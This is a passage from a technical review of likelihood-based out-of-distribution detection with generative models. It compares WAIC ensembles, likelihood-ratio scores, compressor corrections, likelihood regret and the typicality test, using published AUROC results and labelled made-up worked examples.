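The one test outside images showed almost no gain. Choi and colleagues trained VAEs on normal credit-card transactions only, then scored 492 fraudulent and 492 normal ones. A single VAE reached an AUROC of 0.946 and the ensemble 0.947. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate fell from 15.7% to 15.2%, a difference of two or three transactions. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.007. The difference between them is more precise because both scores were tested on the same transactions, but a gain of 0.001 would hardly justify four extra networks even if it were real. The plain likelihood already worked here, so the ensemble had no reversal to correct. A classifier trained on examples of fraud reached an AUROC of 0.991.

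The GAN results are harder to use because part of the published table looks wrong. The table compares a single discriminator with the variance across an ensemble of discriminators. For Fashion-MNIST, all eight ensemble figures match those for the VAE's rate term in the paper's main table. For MNIST, six of the eight match. Four of those six are perfect scores, which could match by chance, but the other two are 0.600 and 0.618. The caption also defines the rate, although the table has no rate column. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong column.

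The figures show no such overlap for CIFAR-10, the remaining dataset. There, the ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.572 to 0.744 on CelebA and from 0.491 to 0.626 on ImageNet32, but did worse than a single discriminator on SVHN (0.623 against 0.683). Choi and colleagues conclude that ensembling makes GANs far more effective detectors, but the largest gains behind that claim are in the two doubtful columns. They also acknowledge that the GAN ensembles do not outperform WAIC.

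### The failed replications

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues planned to use WAIC as a baseline for their typicality test but left it out because they couldn't reproduce the published result. They computed it with five Glow networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the original histograms, SVHN had lower and more widely spread scores than CIFAR-10. In their replication, the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or were higher, so WAIC could not identify SVHN as the outlier dataset. They published a histogram but no AUROC.

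Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) published a fuller comparison a year later in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also trained five networks per dataset and computed WAIC with the original formula. Alexander Alemi co-wrote both this paper and *WAIC, but Why?*, so the team is unlikely to have misunderstood the method. The table gives some of the AUROCs from the two papers.

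| Test | Choi and colleagues: one network | Choi and colleagues: WAIC | Morningstar and colleagues: likelihood | Morningstar and colleagues: WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet32 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.794 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-10 → upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.506 | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
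| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| Fashion-MNIST → Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.852 |
| Fashion-MNIST → upside-down clothing | 0.668 | 0.740 | 0.702 | 0.473 |

Morningstar and colleagues report WAIC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 → SVHN as 0.06 in their text but 0.143 in their table. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since it matches the plain likelihood's 0.064. With either number, WAIC wrongly ranks the CIFAR-10 image as more of an outlier than the SVHN image in the large majority of pairs.

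The gain on ImageNet32 did replicate, and was larger than in the original. But when Morningstar and colleagues trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, WAIC beat the likelihood in only 7 of 28 tests, did worse in 13 and did equally well in 8. They also list WAIC among the methods that fail when the training set is CelebA and the outliers come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN.

WAIC sometimes does much worse than the plain likelihood. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 0.802, compared with 0.990 for the plain likelihood of Glow. The first term of WAIC is an average of such likelihoods and should rank the images about as well as a single network, so the drop must come from the variance. The variance can reverse a pair that the mean ranks correctly only if it is larger for the inlier than for the outlier, and this must have happened in at least 19% of pairs. So the likelihoods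 from different networks don't always vary less on images like their training data. The poor result for Gaussian noise with the Fashion-MNIST model probably has the same cause, since the plain likelihood separated that noise almost perfectly.

On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, the choice of VAE mattered more than the choice of score. In the original experiment, WAIC improved on the likelihood's AUROC by 0.343. Morningstar and colleagues trained a different VAE, and its likelihood alone improved on the original likelihood by 0.508. They kept the encoder and decoder architecture but replaced the distribution over pixel values, because the original one models mid-grey pixels badly and clothing images have many of them. They also changed the training schedule, so the new pixel distribution may not explain the whole gain. WAIC added only 0.019 to the new likelihood's AUROC, which had little room left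 to improve.

WAIC fails on SVHN with VAEs as well as with Glow. In one comparison using VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on SVHN was 0.14, against 0.04 for the likelihood. WAIC helped with some simple outliers, raising the AUROC from 0.28 to 0.68 for MNIST digits and from 0.16 to 0.62 for constant images. It did worse than the likelihood on photographs, with 0.64 against 0.76 for CelebA. It also partly separated held-out CIFAR-10 images from the training images, with an AUROC of 0.63 where a good score would have 0.5. A plausible reason is that the networks' outputs differ least on images they were all trained on. Disagreement would then partly indicate that an image was not in the training set, even if it comes from the right distribution.

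There is also little sign that newer models would make WAIC work, since the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped heavily in Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching ensemble.

### Why might the Glow results differ?

Only two explanations have been tested directly. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, the original experiment used the Adam optimiser and early stopping, while theirs used RMSprop and a fixed number of steps. They also tried Adam and early stopping, and neither affected the result. The other explanations are conjecture, although the published numbers make some more plausible than others.

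A mistake with the unit of the log-likelihood can't explain the failure that Morningstar and colleagues report. In bits per dimension, WAIC would rank images almost exactly as the mean log-likelihood does, but their WAIC results differ far too much from their likelihood results for that, especially on SVHN → CIFAR-10. The original result must also come from nats or a similar unit, because in bits per dimension the networks' log-likelihoods for a typical SVHN image would have to differ by about one bit per dimension, which is as large as the gap between the two datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues report only one pair of datasets, so their unit is harder to infer.

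When log-likelihoods are measured in nats, however, WAIC is extremely sensitive to how closely the networks agree. In Nalisnick and colleagues' first Glow experiments, SVHN images had higher log-likelihoods than held-out CIFAR-10 images by an average of 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image. WAIC reverses this ordering only if the variance across networks is more than 2,290 larger for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 variance is small, this requires an SVHN standard deviation of about 48 nats, or 0.022 bits per dimension, which is 2% of the gap between the datasets.

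| Standard deviation across networks for SVHN images | Variance in nats² | Does WAIC flag a typical SVHN image? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits per dimension | 450 | No |
| 0.02 bits per dimension | 1,810 | No |
| 0.03 bits per dimension | 4,080 | Yes |

An ensemble with a spread of 0.03 could therefore have an AUROC near 1 while one with a spread of 0.01 has an AUROC near 0, even if both consist of equally good density models. Many details of training could plausibly cause such a difference in spread. If so, the original result and the replications could both be correct, but WAIC would be useless in practice because nobody would know in advance which kind of ensemble they had.

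The only direct evidence is consistent with this. Choi and colleagues observed that the distance of an image's code from the origin varied more between networks for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 48, the middle of the range they report, moving a code outwards by one unit lowers its latent log-density by about 48 nats. A standard deviation of one unit in the radius could therefore be enough, unless changes in the log-determinant cancel the effect. Neither replication reports the variance separately from the mean, so it is unclear whether their networks agreed more closely.

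Regularisation is one possible reason for closer agreement between ensemble members. Morningstar and colleagues found that Glow memorised its training images unless they penalised large weights, and the original paper mentions no such penalty. Networks that memorise may behave more erratically on unfamiliar images, which would help WAIC. But Nalisnick and colleagues also failed to replicate the result, and they don't mention a penalty either.

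Training length alone is unlikely to explain why WAIC failed, because it failed after both a fairly short run and a much longer one. Nalisnick and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 32 images per step, or about 64 passes through CIFAR-10, while Morningstar and colleagues made 250 passes. The original 200,000 steps can't be converted into passes without the batch size.

Architecture remains a possible explanation because nobody has varied it on its own. Morningstar and colleagues copied the Glow design of Nalisnick and colleagues, with three blocks of eight coupling layers, and the two papers share an author, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, so their failures are less independent than two failures would normally be. Choi and colleagues link to code for their VAE and GAN experiments, but for Glow they only refer to the library's defaults, which makes the disputed result the hardest to rerun.

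The choice of networks might explain the gap between AUROCs of 0.143 and 1.00, because a single unusual network in an ensemble of five can inflate the variance for a whole dataset. The choice of test images cannot explain it, since with thousands of images the sampling error of each AUROC is well below 0.01. The original experiment reports one ensemble per dataset, and repeating it with several would show how much of the result was due to chance.

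### Does disagreement work better without the likelihood?

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested their disagreement score $D$, which ignores the average likelihood, on decoders sampled by SGHMC. They compared it with the likelihood and with WAIC from five independently trained VAEs, using 5,000 inliers and 5,000 outliers. In the third test, they trained on eight of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, treated the other two as outliers, and averaged the results over five choices of the held-out pair.

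| AUROC | Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| WAIC, five VAEs | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |
| $D$, one encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| $D$, sampled encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |

WAIC did worse than the likelihood on all three tests, and much worse on SVHN → CIFAR-10. $D$ had a clear advantage on all three. On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, at an 80% true-positive rate, the version of $D$ with sampled encoders had a false-positive rate of 8%, compared with 70% for the likelihood.

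These gains are large partly because the likelihoods were so poor. With Morningstar and colleagues' Glow, the plain likelihood reached 0.990 on SVHN → CIFAR-10, well above the 0.814 of $D$. With their VAE, it reached 0.931 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, slightly above the 0.921 of $D$. These comparisons are rough because the test images and models differ. Still, someone with a fixed amount of computing power might gain as much from a better single model as from many samples of a weak one. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato expect a more sophisticated architecture to improve all the methods, including theirs.

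The results are also hard to compare with the dispute over WAIC, because they are for SVHN → CIFAR-10 and the dispute concerns CIFAR-10 → SVHN. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that their VAE's likelihood did poorly on SVHN → CIFAR-10 and decently on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, contrary to what others had seen. So $D$'s success on their benchmark is weak evidence that it would fix the best-known failure, which is on CIFAR-10 → SVHN.

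Their experiment also changes both the score and the ensemble. $D$ uses models sampled by SGHMC, while WAIC uses independently trained ones, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gain comes from each change. Glazunov and Zarras made a better-controlled comparison, computing all the scores from the same kind of Bayesian VAE. They report that their two scores, the entropy of the model weights and the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, outperformed WAIC, $D$, the typicality test and the averaged likelihood. The standard deviation is essentially WAIC without the mean, so if this result is right, including the mean made WAIC worse in these VAEs.

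## What does comparison with a second, different model add?

WAIC compares networks that differ only in their random starting weights, so it misses any error they share. A likelihood-ratio score compares the trained model with a second model that is different on purpose:

$$r(x) = \log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_2(x)$$

A low value marks an outlier. If both models give simple images a high likelihood, the subtraction removes that advantage and leaves a measure of how much better the model trained on inliers predicts the image. The score therefore depends heavily on the second model, and researchers have tried very different ones.

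### A model of corrupted training data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an input consists of a background $x_B$, such as the black area around a piece of clothing, and content $x_S$ that is specific to the training set. If the two are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. The second network has the same architecture but trains on corrupted copies of the data, in which a random value replaces each pixel with probability $\mu$ (usually 0.1 to 0.3). The corruption should destroy shapes but leave the background statistics mostly intact. If both networks model the background equally well, it cancels:

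$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

Here is a made-up example in nats, for models trained on clothing.

| | Clothing | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Background, under either model | −1,000 | −600 |
| Content, under the main model | −800 | −700 |
| Content, under the second model | −1,100 | −710 |
| Plain log-likelihood | −1,800 | −1,300 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 300 | 10 |

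The digit has the higher likelihood only because its background is easier to predict. The ratio removes the background's contribution and ranks the two images correctly.

With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, averaged over ten runs. WAIC with five PixelCNN++ models reached only 0.146 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. The Fashion-MNIST result used a penalty on large weights in the second network, and the AUROC was 0.973 without it.

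Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from bacterial DNA. They trained a recurrent network on 250-letter fragments from ten genera known before 2011, and used 60 genera discovered after 2016 as outliers. A fragment's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which is little help in telling whether its genus is new. The ratio was much less sensitive to that share and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The best competing method, an adapted version of ODIN, reached 0.697.

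The method did not produce these gains with other kinds of model. When Morningstar and colleagues reran it with Glow and a mutation rate of 0.15, it scored 0.064 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the same as the plain likelihood. They suggest that it suits autoregressive models better. This is plausible because PixelCNN++ computes a separate term for each pixel value, so background terms can cancel one by one. Glow's likelihood has no such terms. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) got only 0.265 on the same pair with VAEs, even with the best of three mutation rates. They argue that a VAE's short code smooths out the background, which weakens the contrast between the two models.

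### A file compressor

A lossless compressor such as PNG can also serve as the second model. A compressor that stores an image in $n$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of about $2^{-n}$. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019), the score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed length and both terms are in bits per dimension. The sign is the opposite of $r$, so high values mark outliers.

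Suppose that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses 3.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 for an SVHN image, roughly as Nalisnick and colleagues measured. If the compressor uses 5.5 and 3.8 bits (made-up values), subtracting these from Glow's values gives scores of −2.0 and −1.4. The SVHN image now looks more outlying, because Glow improves on the compressor by less.

Comparison with a second model is motivated by the finding that likelihood mostly tracks image complexity. When Serrà and colleagues averaged noise images over increasingly large blocks, the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed length was −0.9 or stronger. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, compressed length alone had an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 of Glow's likelihood. Correcting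 the likelihood for compressed length, measured with the newer image compressor FLIF, raised the AUROC to 0.950.

That figure is somewhat optimistic because the inliers in the test were training images, as Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) confirmed by writing to Serrà and colleagues for *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*. A model can fit its training images better than new ones, which makes the training images look less like outliers. In Serrà and colleagues' results, the score partly separated held-out CIFAR-10 images from training images, with an AUROC of 0.618. Schirrmeister and colleagues' reimplementation, with PNG and held-out inliers, got an AUROC of 0.754 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, compared with 0.787 in the original PNG results.

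Serrà and colleagues also report that larger Glow models detect outliers better, but this result may come from a labelling error. In their comparison of model sizes, which supposedly uses PNG throughout, the AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950 when the number of flow steps doubles. Elsewhere they report 0.787 for the larger model with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. The larger model's scores on the other datasets also match the FLIF results, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from a change of compressor.

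The correction can also fail on noise. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that the PNG version had an AUROC of 0.032 on uniform noise, which the plain likelihood separates perfectly. They explain that the VAE's average scores for noise and photographs differ by only 1.86 bits per dimension, against 5.33 for Glow, so the difference in compressed length outweighs the difference in scores. But their VAE figures may be in the wrong unit, because they list an average of 5.98 bits per dimension for the noise, and no model can average below 8 bits on uniformly random values from 0 to 255. If the figures are in nats, the gap is 2.7 bits, and subtracting lengths in bits from log-likelihoods in nats may have caused part of the failure. It probably did not cause all of it, since the score also failed on noise with a Fashion-MNIST model (AUROC 0.453), where the listed averages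 look normal.

### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models rank images by likelihood in almost the same order whatever they were trained on. Between models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images (a broad collection of small web pictures), every rank correlation was above 0.96. Because features common to all images dominate the likelihood, their score subtracts the log-likelihood under a model $p_g$ of general images:

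$$r(x) = \log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_g(x)$$

They train $p_g$ on a million of the Tiny Images, then fine-tune a copy on the inliers to get $p_{\text{in}}$.

The remaining signal is small. The general model encodes CIFAR-10 images at 3.41 bits per dimension and the fine-tuned model at 3.36, so the ratio is +0.05. The general model encodes SVHN at 2.34. If the fine-tuned model encodes it at 2.39, about what Nalisnick and colleagues measured for their CIFAR-10 model, the ratio is −0.05. Likelihood alone favors SVHN by about one bit per dimension, whereas the ratio would favor CIFAR-10 by 0.1, or about 300 bits over 3,072 dimensions.

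This raised Glow's AUROC on CIFAR-10 → SVHN from 0.088 to 0.939. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, with AUROC rising from 0.517 to 0.668. Since this ratio works with Glow, a flow model, the failure in Morningstar and colleagues' rerun probably has more to do with the mutated training data than with flows in general.

The two models also need the same architecture. When Schirrmeister and colleagues subtracted a PixelCNN++ likelihood from a Glow likelihood, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.166. PixelCNN++ is a much better density model than Glow on CIFAR images but has a smaller advantage on SVHN, so the resulting score mostly measured the difference between architectures.

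### The same VAE with a refitted encoder

Xiao and colleagues compare a VAE with a version of itself adapted to the test image. They keep the decoder fixed and train the encoder on that one image for 100 steps. Likelihood regret is the resulting improvement:

$$R(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; \hat q_x) - \mathcal{L}(x; q_\phi)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood, $q_\phi$ is the code distribution from the original encoder, and $\hat q_x$ is the refitted one. The original encoder should already be close to optimal for familiar images, so high regret marks an outlier. For example, if refitting raises the bound from −8,800 to −8,790 nats for a photograph and from −7,700 to −7,660 for a house number, the regrets are 10 and 40. The house number gets the higher outlier score despite its higher likelihood.

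The cancellation is exact in theory. The bound equals the true log-likelihood minus the encoder's error, $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z|x))$, and refitting the encoder does not change the true likelihood. Therefore

$$R(x) = \mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat q_x(z)\,\|\,p(z|x))$$

So regret measures only how badly the encoder handled the image, and it works only if the likelihood estimate is imperfect. The published algorithm estimates both terms from sampled codes. With enough samples, both estimates would converge to the same value and the regret would be zero.

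Regret raised the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.875 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. It also detected noise (0.994) and constant images (0.974) with the CIFAR-10 model, but reached only 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Refitting the decoder along with the encoder brought the SVHN result back to 0.195. Xiao and colleagues explain that a refitted decoder can overfit any image, whether or not it resembles the training data. The true likelihood then changes too and no longer cancels.

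### What happens when the likelihood already works?

The plain likelihood does well on SVHN → CIFAR-10, so this pair shows whether a correction makes detection worse. The Glow results below come from Schirrmeister and colleagues, and the VAE results come from Xiao and colleagues. All of them use held-out inliers.

| Main model | Second model | CIFAR-10 → SVHN: likelihood | CIFAR-10 → SVHN: corrected | SVHN → CIFAR-10: likelihood | SVHN → CIFAR-10: corrected |
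|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | PNG | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.983 | 0.744 |
| Glow | Glow, general images | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| VAE | PNG | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.982 | 0.524 |
| VAE | VAE, corrupted images | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.982 | 0.936 |
| VAE | Same VAE, refitted encoder | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.982 | 0.924 |

Four of the five corrections worsen detection on the second pair, and PNG worsens it most. The greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images helps the likelihood separate this pair, and subtracting the compressed length removes that advantage. Xiao and colleagues saw the same problem with Glow, where the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.518 on SVHN → CIFAR-10 and 0.633 on MNIST → Fashion-MNIST. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues tested pairs of this kind.

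The score for general images is perfect because the second model was trained on pictures very much like the outliers. CIFAR-10 was originally selected from the Tiny Images collection.

### Does the second model assume what outliers look like?

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if outliers follow a known distribution $p_{\text{out}}$, a threshold on $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ catches at least as many of them as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. A ratio score replaces $p_{\text{out}}$ with the second model, so it is the ideal test for outliers that follow that model's distribution, but it is not guaranteed to work for others.

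In Ren and colleagues' method, the assumption enters through the mutation rate and the weight penalty. They argue that a different outlier set is enough to tune both, and use notMNIST letters for the clothing model and greyscale CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-10 model. They also tuned the clothing model without any real outliers, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels mutated, and reached an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST digits. But in the run they print, the same settings reached only 0.414 on notMNIST letters, which is below chance, while the best settings they tried reached 0.798. Their argument is more convincing for bacteria, where genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 provided a natural tuning set.

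Serrà and colleagues' score depends heavily on the choice of compressor, although they call the score parameter-free and describe the compressor as a universal model with no bias towards particular content. On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST with Glow, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three, at 0.974. They suggest using whichever compressor gives the shortest file for each image, which doesn't require any outliers. In their experiments, this was nearly always FLIF.

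Schirrmeister and colleagues accept that their method needs a suitable general dataset, but argue that one is easy to collect because it needs no labels and can be messy. The same general model can also serve many narrower training sets. However, their medical test suggests that it helps if the second model's training data is closer to the outliers. They trained on one type of brain scan and treated three other types as outliers. The AUROC was 0.533 for the likelihood alone, 0.683 with the Tiny Images model as the second model, and 0.783 with a second model trained on all four types of scan.

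Likelihood regret needs no outside data, but it assumes that the encoder will be noticeably worse on outliers than on inliers, and whether that holds depends on the model. Quadrupling the number of channels in the VAE's layers lowered the method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 → SVHN from 0.875 to 0.790. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which raises the regret of held-out inliers too.

Some recent work makes the assumption explicit. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from the Neyman–Pearson ratio and uses a proxy set of outliers to estimate it directly, without modelling either density. Bomatter and colleagues object that a suitable background model can be hard to construct and adds computation. They also describe a method related to likelihood regret that fine-tunes the generative model on each test image.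 Xiao and colleagues' decoder experiment is a reason for caution about that method, at least with VAEs.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, do not use a second density model. They attribute the failure of likelihood-based detection to properties of pixel space, and instead compute a diffusion model's likelihood on the features of a pretrained encoder. They report that this performs on par with state-of-the-art detectors. The encoder still provides outside knowledge about which differences between images matter, much as the pretrained classifier did for Kim and Yoon.

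## How does a typicality test use likelihoods that are too high?

The typicality test needs only one model. It flags inputs whose likelihood is too far above or below the average for the training data. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it can therefore flag images of house numbers because their likelihood is too high. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test for batches of inputs from a single source, and it works much better on batches than on single images.

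### The steps

The test needs a trained model $p$, its $N$ training inputs and some held-out inliers.

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training set, $\hat H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \log p(x_n)$.
2. Draw $M$ held-out inliers at random, with replacement, and compute the gap between their average and $\hat H$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \log p(x_m) - \hat H\,\right|$$

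3. Repeat this $K$ times and take the 99% quantile of the gaps as the threshold. Statisticians call this kind of resampling the bootstrap.
4. Compute the same gap for a batch of $M$ new inputs, and flag the whole batch if the gap exceeds the threshold.

Only the last step happens after deployment, and it requires one likelihood evaluation per input. Unlike WAIC, the test gives the same result whether log-likelihoods are measured in nats or bits.

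The typical set is defined using the model's entropy, which $\hat H$ is meant to estimate. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating the entropy from images that the model generates, which is closer to the definition but worked worse. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, that version never flagged notMNIST letters, even in batches of 25, while the training-set version flagged every such batch. They attribute the worse results to the likelihoods of generated images being more spread out.

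The average negative log-likelihood of the training data estimates $H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$, where $p^*$ is the training distribution. When the model is imperfect, this can differ from the model's own entropy $H(p)$. So the version of the test that works checks whether new inputs have the same average likelihood as the training data, not whether the model would generate them.

### Why batches help

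This made-up example uses values close to Glow's on CIFAR-10. The average negative log-likelihood on the training data is 3.4 bits per dimension, and the values for single inliers follow a Gaussian around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. Ten outliers have values of 2.1, 2.6, 2.3, 2.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.0, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3.

With $M = 1$, 99% of inliers fall within 1.55 of the average, so the threshold is 1.55. The outliers' gaps range from 0.5 to 1.4, so the test misses all ten. With $M = 10$, the outliers' average is 2.4, a gap of 1.0. Averages of ten inliers vary much less, with a standard deviation of $0.6/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.19$, so the threshold falls to 0.49 and the test flags the batch.

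The threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ while the outliers' average gap stays the same, so a large enough batch can reveal any real difference between the averages. But this only works if the whole batch comes from one source. One of these outliers among nine ordinary inliers would move the average by about 0.1, far below the threshold. Noise images with very low likelihoods could cancel out house numbers with very high ones in the average. An internet service that gets a single query from each anonymous user has no single-source batches to test.

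### Batch results

Nalisnick and colleagues used 5,000 held-out inliers to set the threshold, with $K = 50$, and another 5,000 to measure false alarms. They repeated this ten times with different splits. The table gives the average share of outlier batches that the test flagged.

| Model and training set | Outliers | $M = 2$ | $M = 10$ | $M = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
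| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
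| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate was about 1% for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and between 0% and 5% across all the models. Rates somewhat above 1% are unsurprising because the 99% quantile of only 50 gaps depends on the largest one or two, which should give a false-alarm rate of roughly 2% to 4%. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a larger $K$ made little difference.

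Most of the test's power comes from comparing average log-likelihoods, and the bootstrap adds little. With the CIFAR-10 model, an ordinary two-sample t-test on the log-likelihoods flagged 44% of SVHN batches of two and all SVHN batches of ten, almost the same as the typicality test.

PixelCNN's failure on notMNIST is more serious because larger batches did not help. The likelihoods of letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly. A kernel test using the same PixelCNN, which compares gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, flagged every notMNIST batch of ten. The model therefore contains information that distinguishes letters from clothing, but this information is missing from the likelihood values.

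CIFAR-100 photographs were also hard to detect with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. A likely reason is that both datasets consist of similar small photographs from the Tiny Images collection. Nalisnick and colleagues instead call the result unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common.

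### When the averages coincide

The test fails most clearly for Glow trained on CelebA faces, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the outliers. All the likelihood distributions peak at nearly the same value. The gap from the reference value, which is an average over training images, was even smaller for the outlier sets as a whole than for held-out faces, so any threshold that flags the CIFAR images also flags the faces. This can happen because the model usually fits training images slightly better than held-out ones.

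Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, with enough inputs per batch, the test detects any outlier distribution unless its typical set lies inside the model's. The divergence-plus-entropy identity shows what this exception means. For outliers from a distribution $q$, the gap tends towards

$$\big|\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) + H(q) - H(p)\,\big|$$

as the batch grows. It vanishes when the outliers' lower entropy exactly offsets their divergence from the model. A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which leaves more room for such outliers. The Glow results fit this pattern, since the model of house numbers flagged 98% of CIFAR-10 pairs and the model of varied ImageNet photographs flagged only 2%.

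A typicality test can miss outliers that are easy to recognise. Suppose the model is again a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the outliers follow a Gaussian with half its standard deviation and a centre 48 units from the origin. The outliers' average squared length is $48^2 + 3072/4 = 3072$, the same as for inliers, so the test can't detect them at any batch size. Yet along the line between the two centres, the outliers lie on average 48 of the model's standard deviations from the inliers' centre.

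*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* gives an even more extreme example, a vector filled by repeating two numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its squared length is exactly 3,072, so the test rates this regular pattern as more typical than nearly every real sample.

The test misses these inputs because very different inputs can have the same likelihood. In a flow, for example, a latent log-density of −4,000 nats and a log-determinant of −3,200 add up to the same total as −4,300 and −2,900. Morningstar and colleagues found such cancellation in a Glow model they trained on CelebA. CIFAR-10 images had similar totals to the faces but differed clearly from them when the two terms were plotted separately. Nalisnick and colleagues had seen the overlap as a fundamental limitation of the likelihoods such models produce, but Morningstar and colleagues fault the test for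 using only the sum of the two terms.

### One input at a time

With $M = 1$, the gap $|-\log p(x) - \hat H|$ is an outlier score for a single input. The table compares it with the plain likelihood. The Glow results come from Morningstar and colleagues, the flow-matching results from Bomatter and colleagues, and the PixelCNN++ results from *Further Analysis*, which measures the gap from the median inlier instead of the average.

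| AUROC | Glow: likelihood | Glow: typicality | Flow matching: likelihood | Flow matching: typicality | PixelCNN++: likelihood | PixelCNN++: typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.954 | – | – |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

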